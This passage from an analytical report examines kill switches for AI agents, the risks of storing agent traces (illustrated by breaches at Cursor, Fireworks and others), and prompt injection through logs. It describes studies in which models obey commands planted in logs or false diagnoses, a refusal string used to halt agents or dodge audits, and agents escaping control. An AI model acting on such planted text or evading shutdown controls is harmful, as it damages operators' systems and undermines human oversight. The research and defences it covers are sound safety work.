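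The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains how a halt works in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). A monitoring model reads a job's reasoning and actions. If it detects something serious, it sends the job's identifier to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. When the job next requests output, the software running the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores (caches) recent permissions instead of checking with Control Room every time. OpenAI wants to make the halt immediate.

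Control Room also "fails closed". If it breaks down, is switched off or is tampered with, the software refuses every request from the jobs it covers until Control Room is working again. A model therefore cannot escape control by disabling it. This matters because OpenAI's agents had gained administrator control of one of its servers before the July break-in.

A fast switch is useful only if someone decides to use it, and OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the alert on 27 June. A rule from August addresses this hesitation more directly than Control Room does. Under the rule, OpenAI halts the process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

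THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) describes a draft that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, Microsoft's models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The company had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Training models to cooperate with shutdown would be useful, but it would not replace a shutdown mechanism that works when a model doesn't cooperate.

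Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave a broader reason for such controls in October. He argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or come under someone else's control, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, October 2026).

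Abelson and colleagues would recognise the danger that Nadella describes, because giving an employee too much access also concentrates risk. The two arguments conflict only if the authorised person must work for the vendor. Giving the switch to the shop's own manager would satisfy Nadella's principle equally well.

### Where the wiretap analogy holds

The analogy is closest for prompt edits, configuration flags and steering. Like the hidden software in Athens, they can operate without the customer's knowledge, and one break-in at the vendor could affect every customer at once. If an intruder made the refund agent slightly more generous to certain accounts, the agent would still answer politely and pay most people correctly, so the shop might not notice the change.

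A stop control is different because it exposes no data. If someone halts the refund agent, the shop will also notice quickly, whereas Juniper took about three years to find the altered code. But the harm begins at once, and its size depends on how much people rely on the service. The shop's staff can pay refunds by hand for a few days, but a hospital that had handed its medicine orders to an agent might have nobody left who knew how to handle them.

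Federal agencies ran into this kind of dependence when they dropped Claude, although nobody had hacked them. Trump's order gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out, but Lin's ruling describes many agencies cutting off access almost immediately. On 2 March the Department of Health and Human Services was still telling employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The National Nuclear Security Administration told teams to pause agency-funded work that used Anthropic's models. The government did this without a vendor's stop control, so removing such controls would not protect a service from a decision by its own management.

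Failing closed also suits research better than a public service. If Control Room breaks, researchers lose some time. But if a hospital's agent stopped whenever it lost its connection to the vendor's control system, an outsider could halt it by disrupting that connection. OpenAI uses separate arrangements for taking down its public services.

A customer that rents a model on the vendor's machines cannot remove the vendor's ability to stop it, so it needs another way to do the work if that happens. A customer that runs its own copy can keep the stop control for itself, so the vendor doesn't need permanent access. The vendor can still send patches, which the customer can test before installing. This can delay urgent patches, and a customer that ignores one remains exposed.

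*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office, reported that US lawmakers were stepping up efforts in August 2026 to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. If a law required a switch that vendors or officials could use on every customer's system, the switch would have the same weakness as the wiretap access under CALEA, because anyone who stole control of it could halt all those systems. If the law only required each operator to be able to stop its own system, as the EU AI Act will for high-risk uses, an attacker would have to take over each operator's switch separately.

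## Do stored traces cost more than they return?

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent. In autumn 2026 an attacker copied some of the company's old traces, found working credentials in them and used these to get into its internal tools. Cursor did not need the traces to run its product, so people who want fewer records can fairly ask why it still had them. Anyone arguing for fuller records has to show that old traces are useful often enough to justify this kind of risk.

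### How old traces led to a malicious extension

Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, traces the attack back to Fireworks AI, a company that trains and runs AI models for other businesses. To share data with Fireworks, Cursor had given it a read-only key to a storage bucket, a kind of online folder. The key leaked from Fireworks, and the attacker used it to copy data from the bucket.

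The bucket held traces of coding sessions, mostly from 2025. They came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, so Cursor was allowed to train models on them. Cursor had failed to redact credentials in a small number of the traces.

The attacker used those credentials to get into some of the outside software services Cursor uses and reached archived source code, customer support emails, summaries of some conversations with the agent, and credentials that users had sent to the support team. Cursor does not say whose credentials were in the traces. Some presumably belonged to its own employees, since they gave access to the company's tools.

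The attacker had started with a read-only key. On 29 October they used another stolen credential to plant malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code editor extension in the cache that served Cursor's extension marketplace, which gave them a way to put software on other people's computers. The copies stayed there for about 11 hours before Cursor removed them.

The attacker got traces from fewer than 0.05% of users and API credentials from fewer than 0.01% of customers, and at most 5,000 users may have received the malicious extension. These may not be the same people. Someone who had always used Privacy Mode would have had no traces in the bucket but could still have installed the extension. Storing one person's traces can therefore harm someone else who refused to have any stored.

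The leak also hurt Cursor in ways the percentages don't measure. Cursor replaced every credential in use on its internal systems, rebuilt its extension marketplace and temporarily switched off far more services than the evidence required. The damage could have been much worse, but the attacker never reached the separate code-hosting system from which Cursor ships its editor, so the official updates were not compromised.

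By October 2026, any trace from 2025 was at least nine months old. If Cursor had deleted traces after six months, the attacker would have found the bucket nearly empty. That might not have prevented the break-in, because the useful credentials could have been in one of the few newer traces. If they were in the older traces, nobody had replaced them for most of a year.

### What Fireworks lost

Fireworks found on 6 October that someone was misusing its internal credentials. In its first bulletin, the company said the intruder had reached secrets that customers stored for test jobs, and that it had no evidence of access to datasets. By 9 November it had found that the intruder also reached billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, datasets and incomplete models. David (2026) describes these disclosures in *Fireworks AI Breach* and notes that Fireworks has not explained how the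 credentials leaked.

On 24 October an attacker also got in through an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks's development machines. One person familiar with the matter said this second breach involved tens of thousands of files, some with customer data, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). No public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all the losses Fireworks's customers reported.

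Fireworks linked the first breach to a criminal group that makes money from "LLMjacking", or stealing access to AI models and reselling it. The victim pays for whatever the buyers use. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, quotes Google's investigators, who had seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and totals of up to $1 million. These thieves would want a stolen trace mainly for the keys in it, since an ordinary conversation, such as one about a cracked kettle, is worth very little to them.

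Uber, another Fireworks customer, lost drivers' licence data rather than traces, so deleting old traces would not have protected the drivers. According to David, the attacker used the vendor's valid credentials to read the data from a cloud environment that Uber had built for the vendor, and Uber's alerts did not go off.

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, had an incident closer to Cursor's. Its Insights feature showed customers how they were using AI, and Notion used Fireworks to sort chats into categories for it. The attackers got some of the transcripts. Notion (2026) says under 1% of workspaces were affected. So a feature meant to give customers more oversight of their AI had created another set of conversations that attackers could steal.

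Notion had left the results of tool calls out of these records. For the vast majority of affected workspaces, it had also left out any label showing who wrote a chat or where it came from. A thief would have to identify people from the text itself, which is possible if someone typed a name or pasted in a contract. Notion told affected customers to replace any password or key they had pasted into a chat.

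On 2 November Fireworks told Notion about the theft, which at first seemed to affect only synthetic test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning, and on 4 November it deleted everything it had stored with Fireworks. On 6 November Fireworks said that the attackers might have reached real customer data. Deleting the data could not remove the copies the attackers had already made. It might even have made the investigation harder, since Notion identified the transcripts by analysing a dataset that Fireworks gave it on 8 November. If no copy had survived, Notion would have had trouble working out whom to warn.

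### Leaks from other monitoring services

Braintrust, a platform for testing and observing AI systems, discovered on 4 May 2026 that hackers had got into one of its cloud accounts. The account probably gave them access to the keys that customers use to reach AI models. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that one customer was confirmed to have been harmed and three others saw suspicious spikes in AI usage. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security told the site that every such tool becomes a "credential warehouse".

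That is a fair criticism of observability platforms, but not of stored traces. Customers had given Braintrust these keys on purpose, and Braintrust kept them as account settings. The hackers would still have found the keys if Braintrust had deleted each trace after an hour.

Warp, whose software lets developers direct coding agents, disclosed in October 2026 that an attack on one of its vendors had exposed agent traces and usage data. Its chief executive, Zach Lloyd, said that "roughly 1% of Warp users may have been impacted" (BleepingComputer, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Warp Vendor Attack Exposed AI Agent Logs and Telemetry*, 2026). Warp's website lists at least 800,000 users, so this would be about 8,000 people. Warp said it had detected the attack within hours, but it did not say whether the traces contained source code, prompts or credentials, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the leak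 was.

LiteLLM, which makes gateway software for AI models, reported in March 2026 that its logging had been recording credentials. Customers can add checks to the gateway, called guardrails, that a request must pass. Some guardrails returned their result along with the entire request, including the headers where callers put their keys. LiteLLM's logging code wrote these results to cost logs and traces without removing the headers, so anyone who could open those records could read the keys.

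LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exposure, not a theft, and version 1.82.3 fixed the fault. The report gives the duration as unknown and advises customers to check whether they still have logs from the affected period. A customer who deleted logs after two weeks would have had only two weeks of keys to worry about, rather than all those logged since the fault began.

OpenAI used a company called Mixpanel to analyse visits to its developer website, but Mixpanel never received the text of prompts or responses. In November 2025 an attacker exported a Mixpanel dataset containing users' names, email addresses, rough locations, browser details and account identifiers. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says that the dataset contained no prompts, responses, passwords or keys. OpenAI warned users to expect convincing fake emails and stopped using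 Mixpanel. The breach still harmed the people whose data was taken, but they had no keys to replace, and the attacker got no direct way into anyone's systems.

### How missed credentials accumulate

A simple sum shows how the length of storage affects the risk. Suppose the online shop has grown and its refund agent now produces 5,000 traces a day. The shop redacts them, but one trace in every 10,000 still contains a credential that the software missed. If the shop keeps traces for 400 days, the number of credentials in storage is

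5,000 × 400 ÷ 10,000 = 200

If it keeps them for 14 days, the number is 7. Redaction that misses a tenth as many would cut these figures to 20 and 0.7.

The two retention periods are LangSmith's, which keeps traces for 14 days by default and offers an extended period of 400 days, according to LangChain's *Can I recover deleted traces in LangSmith?* The rate of one in 10,000 is invented but plausible, since researchers who decoded hidden reasoning from public repositories found about one credential in every 1,700 blocks.

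One credential may be enough for a break-in. If any credential will do, a thief is almost as well off with 7 as with 200, so shorter storage helps little until it reduces the number to around one, where the thief has a real chance of finding nothing. If missed credentials are scattered at random and a store holds n of them on average, the chance that it holds at least one is 1 − e⁻ⁿ.

Some credentials aren't worth stealing, though, because they have expired or open only a test account. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that one in 20 missed credentials still works and gives access to something important.

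| Storage and redaction | Average number of missed credentials | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least one important one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 days, ordinary redaction | 200 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 14 days, ordinary redaction | 7 | 99.9% | 30% |
| 400 days, better redaction | 20 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 14 days, better redaction | 0.7 | 50% | 3% |

If every credential is dangerous, neither measure achieves much alone, and both together still leave the thief with an even chance. Shorter storage helps more than better redaction here if only a few credentials are dangerous, because it cuts the total about 29-fold instead of tenfold. The case for deleting traces early therefore depends partly on how many of the company's credentials would give access to something important.

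The calculation overstates the risk of long storage in one respect, because older credentials are less likely to still work. If the shop replaced every key after 90 days, and traces caught keys at random points in their lives, only about 22 of the 200 credentials in the 400-day store would still be valid, compared with between six and seven of the 7 in the 14-day store. Replacing keys regularly therefore removes most of the extra credential risk from old traces. It does not protect customers' names and addresses, which an attacker could look for in two million traces in the 400-day store, compared with 70,000 in the 14-day store.

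In another respect, the calculation makes both look better than they are, because it assumes that misses are rare and unrelated. A fault like LiteLLM's could copy a key from every request that passed through a certain guardrail, so the shop might collect thousands of exposed keys in a day. Deleting traces after 14 days would not help much if the thief got in before then.

The law can also set a minimum retention period. The EU AI Act will require logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. If a company with the shop's traffic met this duty by keeping full traces with ordinary redaction, it would have about 90 credentials that redaction missed in storage at any time. It could avoid storing most of them if event data alone satisfied the law.

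### What old traces are used for

Debugging mostly concerns recent events. An engineer who changes the refund agent's prompt on Monday wants to know by Tuesday whether the agent has started refunding the wrong people. Product defaults seem to reflect this. For ordinary software, Splunk's monitoring service keeps traces for eight days, or longer if someone opens them in that time, according to *Configure extended trace retention*.

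LangSmith, made by LangChain, also stores some traces for longer. LangChain's *Why are my traces being automatically upgraded to extended retention?* explains that a trace moves from 14 days of storage to 400 when someone adds feedback to it, when it matches an automated rule, or when it joins a queue for human review. LangChain considers these traces more valuable. This is an assumption rather than a measurement, but a sensible one, since a trace that drew a complaint is more likely to matter later than one that nobody looked at.

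The rule can also lengthen retention in a way that a customer might not expect, because automated feedback counts. If the shop has a program that scores every refund, every trace moves to 400-day retention unless someone changes the setting. Monitoring its agent more carefully would then put the shop in the first row of the table when it thought it was in the second.

Companies' spending on longer storage is not a reliable measure of how much they value old traces, because the automatic upgrades meant that some paid the higher price without deciding to. In 2024 LangSmith charged $0.50 per thousand traces kept for 14 days and $5 per thousand kept for 400 days, according to LangChain's *Data Retention*. At 5,000 traces a day, the shop would have paid about $900 a year for the shorter period and $9,100 for the longer one.

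Training is a better reason to keep text for a long time. A conversation from last year can still teach a model how people ask for refunds, and a test built from an old failure stays useful for as long as the failure could come back. Developers copy traces into datasets for this purpose. LangSmith never deletes these copies on a schedule, according to LangChain's *usage and billing*. Langfuse lets a project delete its traces after as little as three days, but its *Data Retention* says that dataset items saved from those traces remain.

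This makes a short deletion rule less protective than it looks. Cursor's traces were stored for "historical offline analysis", separate from its live traffic, and a 14-day limit on its main trace store would not have emptied a bucket the limit didn't cover. Training and testing don't need every trace, though. The shop's engineers can't read two million traces, but they can pick 300 useful ones, read each one, and remove the secrets before saving it.

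Investigators have the strongest case for keeping old traces, because they can't know in advance which ones will matter. How far back they need to look varies widely. After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face was investigating events from the previous few days, while OpenAI had to go back to April. A 14-day retention limit would probably have kept what Hugging Face needed but deleted records essential to OpenAI's investigation.

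Deletion, like theft, is irreversible. LangSmith has no undo for deleted traces, and LangChain's support staff cannot restore them. If a shop deletes traces after 14 days and a customer complains 20 days after a chat that the agent insulted her, the shop cannot read what the agent wrote unless she kept a copy.

The shop can keep some information longer than the text at much lower risk. LangSmith's monitoring graphs keep working after the traces behind them expire, because they draw on metadata that the platform keeps longer. The shop could likewise keep each refund's amount, time, order number and result for a year or more. Mixpanel's case is a reason to leave out names and email addresses where an order number is enough.

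For the shop, then, the drawbacks of keeping every customer's full conversation for 400 days seem to outweigh the benefits. It would meet nearly all its needs by keeping conversation text for 14 days, event data for longer, and a small, checked set of old failures. A developer still has good reason to keep records of its own test runs for longer.

### What zero data retention costs an investigator

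A company can go further and ask its model provider to store nothing. Fireworks says that its inference service, which runs models for customers, has zero data retention on by default, as do two of its other products. According to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, Fireworks has found no evidence that prompts or outputs from inference leaked. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, points out that an asterisk on the promise in Fireworks's privacy notice leads to a separate document on data handling, so the meaning of "zero" may depend on the terms in that document.

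If Fireworks is right, the setting worked as intended. Cursor also reports that the attacker did not get its active requests. But the setting covered only one route by which customers' data reached Fireworks. Cursor's stolen traces were in a bucket it had chosen to share, and Notion's transcripts were in a dataset. Customers who saw "zero data retention" on the product page would have been wrong to assume that Fireworks's systems held nothing worth stealing.

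Zero data retention removes evidence that investigators could use, as well as risk. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks show up only across several interactions. One person might probe a model's safeguards many times or spread an attack over several accounts, or an agent might carry on after being told to stop. Existing safety systems that work with zero data retention judge each interaction separately, so they can miss a pattern in which every request looks harmless. For this reason, some recent deployments of advanced models have required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content.

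OpenAI's proposed answer is Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in August 2026 and planned to start introducing in September. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. The customer either keeps the text on its own machines or stores it with OpenAI, encrypted with keys only the customer controls. When the system finds a problem, OpenAI learns the type of activity, but its staff cannot read the conversation. The customer investigates using its own records and can choose to share them.

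Having customers store the text and share it with OpenAI would recover some of what zero data retention loses, but only because somebody is storing the text again. A bank with a good security team may well keep it safer than OpenAI would, but a small shop may protect it less well. A customer who is itself under suspicion would have little reason to share the text. In that case, OpenAI could still act on the automated signal, but its staff would have no transcript to check for a false alarm.

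Even under this setting, OpenAI keeps images that automated systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. Staff review and report them because the law requires providers to report such material.

### Data that would settle the question

A trace is worth keeping for another day if the expected benefit of doing so is greater than the expected cost:

benefit = chance that someone needs the trace that day × what it saves them

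cost = chance that a thief copies the store that day × harm from this trace + price of storage

The chance that anyone will need a stored trace probably falls quickly at first and then slowly. The harm it could cause also falls as credentials expire, but customers' addresses stay sensitive for years. The right time to delete the trace is when the harm permanently outweighs the benefit of keeping it, and nobody can determine that without knowing how fast each falls.

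Observability companies are well placed to measure how useful stored traces are. Splunk's service already has to register when somebody opens a trace, because that triggers longer storage. A platform could publish how old traces are when people open them, and ask a sample of those people whether event data would have worked as well. If 99% of useful visits came within two weeks, the case for keeping everything for 400 days would look weak for most businesses.

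To estimate the harm, a company could scan its old traces with the best available software, count the credentials that earlier redaction missed, and test how many of its own still work at each age. The results would replace the two invented numbers in the shop's calculation, one in 10,000 and one in 20. Companies that suffer a breach could help by reporting the ages of the stolen traces, as Cursor did roughly with "mostly from 2025", and especially the ages of those containing working credentials.

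The chance of theft is harder to estimate because breaches become public but the total number of trace stores does not. Insurers might be able to work out a rate if they asked every customer how much text it stored and for how long, then compared the answers with the claims filed.

Counting how often people open stored traces would also undervalue rare investigations. A company might go years without anyone opening a trace more than a month old, then need an older one to explain a serious break-in. A proper study would have to include investigations that failed because the records were gone. These are easy to miss, since an investigator who finds nothing often can't tell whether there was anything to find.

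## Can logs and test hooks be trusted when outsiders can write to them?

Logs copy what users type, so a customer who enters an order number that doesn't exist can write a line in the shop's log without a login to its servers. This is a problem for the arguments for keeping traces, which are based on the assumption that a record only informs whoever reads it.

Attackers who can write to logs have long planted false entries to confuse investigators. The danger is greater when the software that handles the log text can also act on it.

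### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to record events, and thousands of other software packages include it. In July 2013 its maintainers accepted a volunteer's feature meant to make data easier to store and retrieve, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the report of a US government inquiry. The feature replaced certain expressions with information that it looked up, sometimes on another computer.

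Log4j also applied the feature to the text of log messages, which a logging library should only store. The maintainers' public notice, *CVE-2021-44228* (Goers, 2021), states that anyone who controlled part of a message could make Log4j load and run code from elsewhere. A stranger could therefore take over a machine by sending it text that it would log.

The flaw, known as Log4Shell, scored 10 out of 10 for severity. An engineer at Alibaba reported it on 24 November 2021, but details became public before a fix was ready. Five days after the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks per second. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks. The review board found less exploitation than many experts had predicted but expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

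Removing the feature worked well because Log4j can record messages without fetching anything. The first fix, on 10 December, switched the feature off by default. Within days the maintainers had removed the handling of such expressions in messages, as The Register's *Apache takes off, nukes insecure feature at the heart of Log4j* (2021) reported.

A language model that reads logs can't be fixed the same way. Companies use it to interpret text, so they can't remove that ability as a separate feature.

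### How often agents obey planted commands

Some companies now give an agent their logs after a fault and let it find and fix the cause. The log, like a user's message, reaches the model in the same sequence of tokens as its instructions.

In April 2026, *LogJack* tested how models respond to commands planted in logs and similar records. Its 42 test cases covered five categories: application logs, error reports, software build output, account activity records, and logs from small programs that run on demand. Thirty-two cases contained a planted command, such as one to widen someone's permissions, copy data out or run an outsider's program. The other ten were harmless controls. Each of eight models received every case five times under each of three sets of instructions, and the test software intercepted the commands before they could run.

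In the trials for the first three columns below, the agent was told it could run commands to investigate and fix problems. In those for the last column, it was told to report its findings and fix nothing.

| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command, attack logs | Issued any dangerous command, harmless logs | Issued the planted command when told only to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
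| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Six of the eight models issued commands that would have run an attacker's program on the company's machines. Neither Claude model did so.

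Recognising an attack did not always stop a model from acting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted text in 72% of trials and never issued the planted command, but it issued a different dangerous command in 19.4% of trials. It issued no dangerous commands when the logs were harmless, so the planted text probably had some effect. The results don't support the same conclusion for Claude Opus 4.6, which issued dangerous commands about as often without planted text. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed the most suspicious part of a planted command and issued the rest, which would have changed a setting in the production system.

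Llama's 44% on harmless logs suggests that logs can cause problems even without an attacker. Some of those logs described repairs that staff had already finished, to test whether a model would repeat them. An agent that treats every command in a log as a task could damage a system by rerunning old commands.

Commercial filters for prompt injection barely helped. Microsoft's caught one of the 32 attacks, Google's caught none, and Amazon's did not inspect the results of tool calls. An open-source filter caught one attack and wrongly flagged a harmless case. All of them detected the same planted text when it appeared without a log's timestamps and service names around it. In response to a report of the problem, Google said that its reward program for security flaws does not cover such bypasses.

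### False diagnoses

An attacker can also mislead an agent with a false diagnosis, which doesn't look like an order. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) planted such diagnoses in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* ("AIOps" means using AI to run computer systems). Their attacker, who had no account and knew nothing about the agent, sent faulty requests to an application so that its error records would contain a plausible explanation of the fault and a harmful repair.

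The researchers tried this on three test applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking system. They used two agent designs, each running on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, and three harmful repairs. One repair installed software from an untrusted source, another went back to a version with known flaws, and the third weakened a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, and in 90% of the 180 runs the agent proposed or carried out the attacker's repair. Another model judged whether the agent's repair matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no mistakes when they checked 20 of its decisions by hand.

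Ordinary prompt injections, which tell a model to drop its task, failed every time in the setting where the false diagnoses had worked best. In just over half of those runs, the agent recognised that somebody was attacking the system. False diagnoses do better because the agent is looking for a cause and a repair, and the log seems to supply both. This may also explain why filters from Microsoft and Meta caught none of the false diagnoses, and a research tool called DataSentinel caught only 15%.

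The hotel system was the hardest to attack, but attacks on it still succeeded 82% of the time. Outsiders could get text into only one kind of record, which stored the web addresses of requests, and the encoding of those addresses garbled the planted text. So recording less of what outsiders type gives some protection, but in this case not nearly enough.

### Marking or removing strangers' text

People often reply that software should treat log text as data, never as instructions. The easy way to do this is to label the text. OpenClaw, a scaffold for personal assistants, puts markers around outside content and names its source as external. However, the model may still follow instructions in the labeled text.

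Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how much labels help when a model reads security logs. An attacker who wants to hide a break-in can include text that plays it down in the same request that carries the attack. They tested GPT-4o mini on classifying log entries, summarising them and recommending a response, under four kinds of attack and four levels of defence.

| Defence | Average success of the attacks |
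|---|---|
| None | 26.6% |
| Fields labelled as untrusted data | 17.3% |
| Labels, with suspicious phrases filtered out | 13.2% |
| Labels, with answers limited to fixed forms | 11.8% |

Success rates varied widely by type of attack. Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions never got a malicious entry classified as harmless. False claims of authority succeeded in 68% of cases without a defence, 15% with labels, and 33% when the researchers also limited the model to fixed answers. A defence that helps on average can therefore do worse against a particular attack.

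Summaries were the most vulnerable. Text that imitated the log's structure corrupted 96% of them without a defence and 38% with fixed forms. Most of the corrupted summaries left out the attack or played it down instead of declaring it harmless, so a check for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of them. These figures come from one small model and artificial logs, and the rates for other models could be very different. The warning still seems important, because a manager who reads only the summary has no reason to open the log.

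Removing the text works much better than labelling it. Pasquini and colleagues built a defence called AIOpsShield that does this. Before the agent goes into service, the defender sends a harmless marker through every input the application accepts and finds where it appears in the logs. Software then writes a template for each such record. Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield uses the templates to replace whatever an outsider typed with a neutral placeholder, such as "User 12". The same text always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can still see that one user caused 40 errors. Engineers can still read the original log.

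When the researchers reran their attacks against this defence, none succeeded. The defence barely reduced the agent's own success rate. On 12 kinds of fault, with three attempts at each, the agent succeeded 18 times out of 36 without AIOpsShield and 17 times with it. That difference could easily be chance, but an agent that already fails half the time is not a very sensitive test of whether the defence harms performance.

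The result has two limits. The researchers reran the same attacks and did not test the defence against an attacker who knew about the templates and searched for an input the defender had missed. AIOpsShield also might not recognise records without a regular structure.

A more basic problem is that the method works well only when strangers' text is of little use. This is mostly true when a server has failed, since an engineer looking for a wrong setting rarely needs to know what a customer typed. But in the kettle trace, an agent checking the refund or looking for prompt injections has to read the customer's own words. The defence with the best results therefore suits ordinary server logs much better than the full traces needed to understand AI agents.

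A company can still limit how often a log-reading agent opens text written by outsiders. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that records hold identifiers, labels and hashes (short fingerprints of the content), with pointers to the full text. The paper recommends this because of the cost of storing everything, but it would also let the agent do much of its work before opening anything an outsider wrote.

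### Limiting what a log-reading agent can do

If an agent has to read hostile text, its operator can still restrict what it does next. In *LogJack*, telling the models to report and not fix anything cut the rate at which seven of the eight issued planted commands to almost zero. But Llama still issued them in 30% of trials, because an instruction is only more text in the model's input. An agent with no tool for running commands can't run one, whatever it has read. *LogJack* suggests using ordinary software to let the agent read freely, require a person's approval before it changes anything, and block the most dangerous commands outright.

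These permissions need to cover logging too. In *Log-To-Leak*, Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that a tool presented as a logger can leak data, because agents often sent it the user's request and the results after finishing the task. They want the software that runs the agent, not the model, to authorise such extra calls.

A read-only agent can still mislead the person who reads its report. The evidence is thinnest here, because none of these experiments tested whether engineers would approve an agent's recommendation. Pasquini and colleagues give a reason to think engineers could be misled. Their agents often supported the false diagnosis with true details that the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact version of the server software. An engineer who sees correct internal details may trust the rest. But an engineer who knows the system might ask why an error message contains advice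 on how to repair it. A simple test would be to show engineers a mixture of real and planted diagnoses and count how many of each they approve.

Newer models may also do better than these figures suggest. Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, describes a public challenge in which people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, trying to make it reveal its secrets, and nobody succeeded. The same model issued planted commands in 8.8% of *LogJack*'s trials, but there it had permission to fix whatever it found, while the email assistant had explicit rules against running commands from emails or revealing credentials. With instructions to fix nothing, Opus issued a planted command in only one of 160 *LogJack* trials. Clear limits on the task seem to matter as much as the choice of model.

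All the attacks in these studies took place in test environments, where the agents could run commands more freely than many real ones can. The results show that log text can steer an agent with broad powers, but they don't show how many companies run such an agent or how often a reviewer would catch the mistake.

### Anthropic's test string

Text planted in a log works only if it persuades the model. For a time, outsiders could also use a piece of text that Anthropic had designed to work on Claude without persuading it.

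Starting with the Claude 4 models, separate classifiers could stop an answer partway through if they detected a possible violation of Anthropic's rules. The customer's software then received a signal that Claude had refused, but no explanation to show the user. The software had to remove the refused message from the conversation before continuing, or every later request would also fail. Anthropic published a string in its documentation that triggered a refusal every time, so developers could test how their software handled refusals without having to write something that broke the rules.

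Somebody put Anthropic's refusal string on the Wikipedia talk page of an AI agent that blogs as clawtom. Each time the agent's scheduled program fetched the page, its session ended. Anyone with a Wikipedia account could have added it. In *The Refusal String Attack*, clawtom (2026) compares the string to the EICAR test file, a harmless piece of text that antivirus programs flag by design so that people can check a scanner without using real malware.

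An antivirus scanner that finds the EICAR test file can isolate it and continue scanning other files, but Anthropic's string stopped the whole conversation, whether it came from the developer, a web page, a shared document or a log. If the software saved the conversation and sent it back with each new request, a single copy could block Claude until somebody deleted it. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* also points out that an attacker could use the string to find out whether a service was built on Claude, since only those services would stop.

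Some people used the string to keep Claude away from their own work. The blogger Aphyr, tired of spam written by language models, added it to every page of a blog. Claude then paused the chat when someone asked about those pages. Another site owner, cerement, suggested putting it in code repositories. These owners had a better claim than the Wikipedia vandal to decide who read their pages, but the string worked equally well for both, so anyone who published text online could use it to interrupt other people's software.

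Besides interrupting chats, the string could have helped someone evade inspection. In *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, Olejnik considered an automated audit in which Claude decides which checks to run on a document. If the document contained the string, Claude would stop before any check began, and poorly written software might record the audit as finished. Olejnik advises marking such an audit "assessment incomplete" and retrying it another way. That is sensible even without a test string, since a model can refuse or fail for many reasons.

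Frichette called the problem an integration risk, not a vulnerability in Claude, because developers could filter out the string and reset blocked conversations. But every developer would have had to filter every source of text, while Anthropic could fix the problem for all of them at once. Frichette reports that Anthropic had done so by May 2026 and that the string no longer causes a refusal. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* now explains how to retry a refused request on another model.

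It would be safer for the developer to request a test refusal through a setting in the request, separate from the text, which the provider would accept only with the developer's credential. A reader of Aphyr's blog expected Anthropic to do something like this. The customer's software would receive the same signal, so the test would work just as well, but a web page or log entry could no longer trigger it. The provider would still need to check properly who was making the request. In SmythOS, debugging headers let callers skip the login.

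Authentication can protect test hooks, but it can't protect logs in the same way. Only the developer has a reason to send a test signal, so a provider can ignore test signals from anyone else. But a shop's log has to include what customers typed, and a customer reporting a cracked kettle can't prove that her message is safe for an agent to read.

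## Can hooks be kept and made safe?

The shop cannot avoid recording text from strangers, but it can decide who reads that text, what else is stored with it, and what a reader can do after reading it. If those decisions are easy to enforce, people who want hooks removed and people who want fuller records have much less to disagree about.

### Controls on who uses a hook

A debug interface can require authentication even when it accepts connections only from its own machine. Local tools usually do this with a session token, like the one Anthropic added to MCP Inspector. Using the token takes a developer a few seconds per session, but it doesn't stop malware already running under the developer's account, which can read the token too. The protection also fails if one route into the program skips the login, as in AutoGen Studio. An automated test would catch that mistake by calling every route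 without a login and blocking the release if any call succeeds.

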